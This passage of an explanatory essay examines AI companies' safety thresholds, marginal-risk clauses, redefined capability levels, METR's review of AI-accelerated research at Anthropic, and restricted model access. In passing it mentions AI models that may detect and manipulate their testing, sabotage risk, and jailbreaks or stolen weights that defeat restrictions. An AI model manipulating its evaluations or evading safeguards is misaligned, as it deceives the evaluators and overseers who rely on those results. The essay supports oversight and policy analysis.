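These clauses are based on the idea of *marginal risk*, the amount one company's model adds to the risk that others already create. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1%. Company A releases a powerful model without safeguards, and the chance rises to 3%. Company B then releases an equally powerful model, also without safeguards, but the chance rises only to 3.2%, because most would-be attackers already use A's.

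If B had gone first, the same release would have added 2 percentage points instead of 0.2. A's release has made the threshold easier for B to meet, although B's model is no safer. B could add strong safeguards, but they would prevent only the 0.2-point increase and might drive customers away.

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument can be right even though it suits a company that wants to keep selling. In the example, B can't do much by acting alone. But Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of this situation, which it wrote had "not yet arisen".

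Critics reply that every company can reason this way. If company A expects company B to release an unprotected model next month, A can argue that its own release makes little difference, and B can argue the same about A. If both release unprotected models, the chance of an attack rises to 3.2%, compared with about 1% if both had used effective safeguards. Ayobami warns that safety decisions may become "reactive and strategic" and wants governments, rather than competing companies, to make them. Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism of OpenAI's clause.

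The companies partly agree. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation. If a law applied to both A and B, neither could use the other's lack of safeguards as an excuse.

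Until then, Anthropic has put some procedural limits on the argument. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. These steps make the argument visible, but people within the company still judge it.

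Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, rather than today's competitors, for at least one of its thresholds. A model reaches the higher level for chemical and biological weapons if it can replace an expert whom a weapons team would have to recruit in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 can't change that comparison, just as later releases couldn't have changed the 2024 reference in California's early bill. A competitor's release could still affect what Anthropic does after a model reaches the level.

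### Do companies understate what their models can do?

If crossing a threshold brings burdensome duties, a company has a reason to find that its model falls below it. Anthropic cited this problem as one reason for its February rewrite, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached the threshold. The admission is evidence of the incentive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ever acted on it.

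Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in September and October 2024, before the declarations described below, had already raised the same concern. They generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and tested, that AI companies shouldn't set them alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suggested to participants that they were.

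Researchers can't look for bunching here, as they did with Japanese car weights, because "significantly help" has no numerical scale. The best available evidence is what companies declared, how they changed their definitions, and whether outsiders with access to the same information agreed.

OpenAI's declarations in 2026 count against the simplest version of the worry, that companies will understate their models' capabilities to stay below their own thresholds. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk as a precaution, though it was uncertain whether the model had reached that level. A company determined to understate its models would have used that uncertainty to stay below the threshold. In September OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High.

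But a company can also gain from declaring that its model is dangerous. When OpenAI announces that a model is dangerously good at hacking, it also tells customers that the model is very good with software. The car makers of the 1970s had less to gain from admitting that they could build clean cars, since buyers wouldn't pay much for cleaner exhaust. An AI company may want to seem capable to its customers and harmless to its regulators, and its declarations alone don't show which motive was stronger.

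### Definitions that changed during the year

Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had reached the lower level for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, which it had rewritten two weeks earlier. In July it revised its threshold for automated AI research. The table compares version 3.4 of the policy with the April version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

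| Part of the definition | April 2026 | July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons: help given | Significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team | Harder to reach |
| Weapons: possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| AI research: pace of progress | Double the rate expected without AI's help | Also double the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help | Harder to reach |
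| AI research: outlook | The trend could lead to greater acceleration | The trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration | Harder to reach |

The change to the weapons level matters because Anthropic then found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", as it reported in its June system card, a public document on a model's tests and risks. That is close to the April wording about help. But it isn't clear that the model would have crossed the April threshold, which also required the weapon to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

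Anthropic said it changed the definition to "better track the threat model of concern". A company might make such a change just before a release to avoid the higher level, or because it noticed a flaw in the wording while testing a new model. Anthropic had only a moderate reason to avoid the higher level, which would have required it to extend existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

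A hypothetical example shows how much the July change to the research threshold could matter. Suppose AI models used to improve by up to 12 points a year without AI's help. A chip shortage then cuts unaided progress to 6 points a year, but AI's help raises it to 13. A company could have crossed the threshold under the April definition, because progress is more than double what it would have been without AI, but the July definition would also require progress to reach 24 points.

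Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady instead of accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but the company made it when its models were approaching the threshold.

### The threshold that Anthropic declared in November

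This research threshold has had the clearest test so far, because outsiders examined the company's internal data. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross an earlier threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on subjective judgements. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which met some of the requirements that crossing the threshold would have triggered.

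METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was just below the threshold of a doubling, but the interval included values above it.

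In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

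On November 2, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. On November 9, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told the investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The last two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count expected as well as observed progress.

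These events fit the idea that companies more readily declare that they have crossed a threshold when the consequences are milder. Under the old policy, Anthropic found that it hadn't crossed a research threshold. Nine months later, after dropping its promise to pause, it declared that it had crossed one. But its models had improved a great deal in the meantime, and the two thresholds were defined differently. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to disclose known risks in its prospectus. One case isn't enough to tell which of these factors led to the declaration.

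Two honest experts can disagree about whether an estimate this close to a threshold crosses it, so METR's disagreement doesn't prove deliberate understatement either. It would be more worrying if a company's judgements repeatedly fell on the side of the threshold that suited the company and outside evaluators' did not.

The November declaration also makes the clause about a significant lead more relevant, because that clause applies if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close. That may be hard to find, since OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

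### One model with different safeguards

Companies have responded to their own cyber and weapons thresholds mainly by controlling who can use an ability. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI gives a small group of selected testers full access. For example, a bank's security team might use Astra to find flaws in the bank's own systems, while the same request from an anonymous customer would be refused.

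Nvidia weakened its chips to get under the export limits. OpenAI instead kept its model's capability, declared that it had reached the threshold, and restricted the model's use.

This may be the purpose of the threshold. These frameworks allow a model with a dangerous ability if safeguards can make it acceptably safe, much as a catalytic converter lets a car meet an emission limit without a smaller engine. Anthropic's policy lists access controls for trusted users among its protections. The company was already planning these controls in October 2024, and intended to check whether each partner was trustworthy and whether the proposed use was beneficial.

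The comparison with a converter is imperfect because drivers rarely try to defeat one in order to cause harm. People do look for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and a thief who copied the weights could remove the restrictions altogether. A restricted version is therefore less safe than a model that never had the ability, because its safety depends on safeguards that can fail.

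Different versions also let a company charge selected customers more, or relax the rules for a large customer whose use is hard to check. Whether the restrictions reduce risk depends on who gets past them and why.

### What outside evaluators could check

An evaluator could start by repeating a company's tests with better tools and more attempts. If the model did much better, the company's result was too low, whether by intent or by accident. The model might also distort the results. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

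Access to unreleased models matters just as much. METR learned of three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. An observer who saw only the public models could have concluded that progress had sped up very little. Unlike the researchers who studied Japanese televisions, METR found better products that weren't on sale. But these models were only weeks or months old, and a company normally needs time to test a new model, so their existence doesn't show that Anthropic held them back because of a threshold.

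When a company changes a threshold, evaluators could also test the same model against the old and new definitions. If Mythos 5 would have reached the April weapons level, readers could then judge whether the company had good reasons for replacing it. For restricted versions, evaluators could try to get past the safeguards and examine a sample of the customers with fuller access.

Anthropic's policy provides some protection against friendly reviewers by barring anyone with a financial interest in the company and requiring the Trust's approval. But it requires a full outside review only if Anthropic concludes both that a model has crossed the research threshold and that the company has removed important information from the public report. A company that understated its model's capabilities would therefore also avoid the compulsory review. The Trust can order a review without such a finding,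 and METR's review took place before the November declaration.

METR's readers also had to take some of its conclusions on trust, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster.

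Claims made under the clauses about competitors are harder to check than a company's claims about its own models. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard on the grounds that a rival's safeguards were weaker, an evaluator would need to examine both companies' safeguards to check this. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic.
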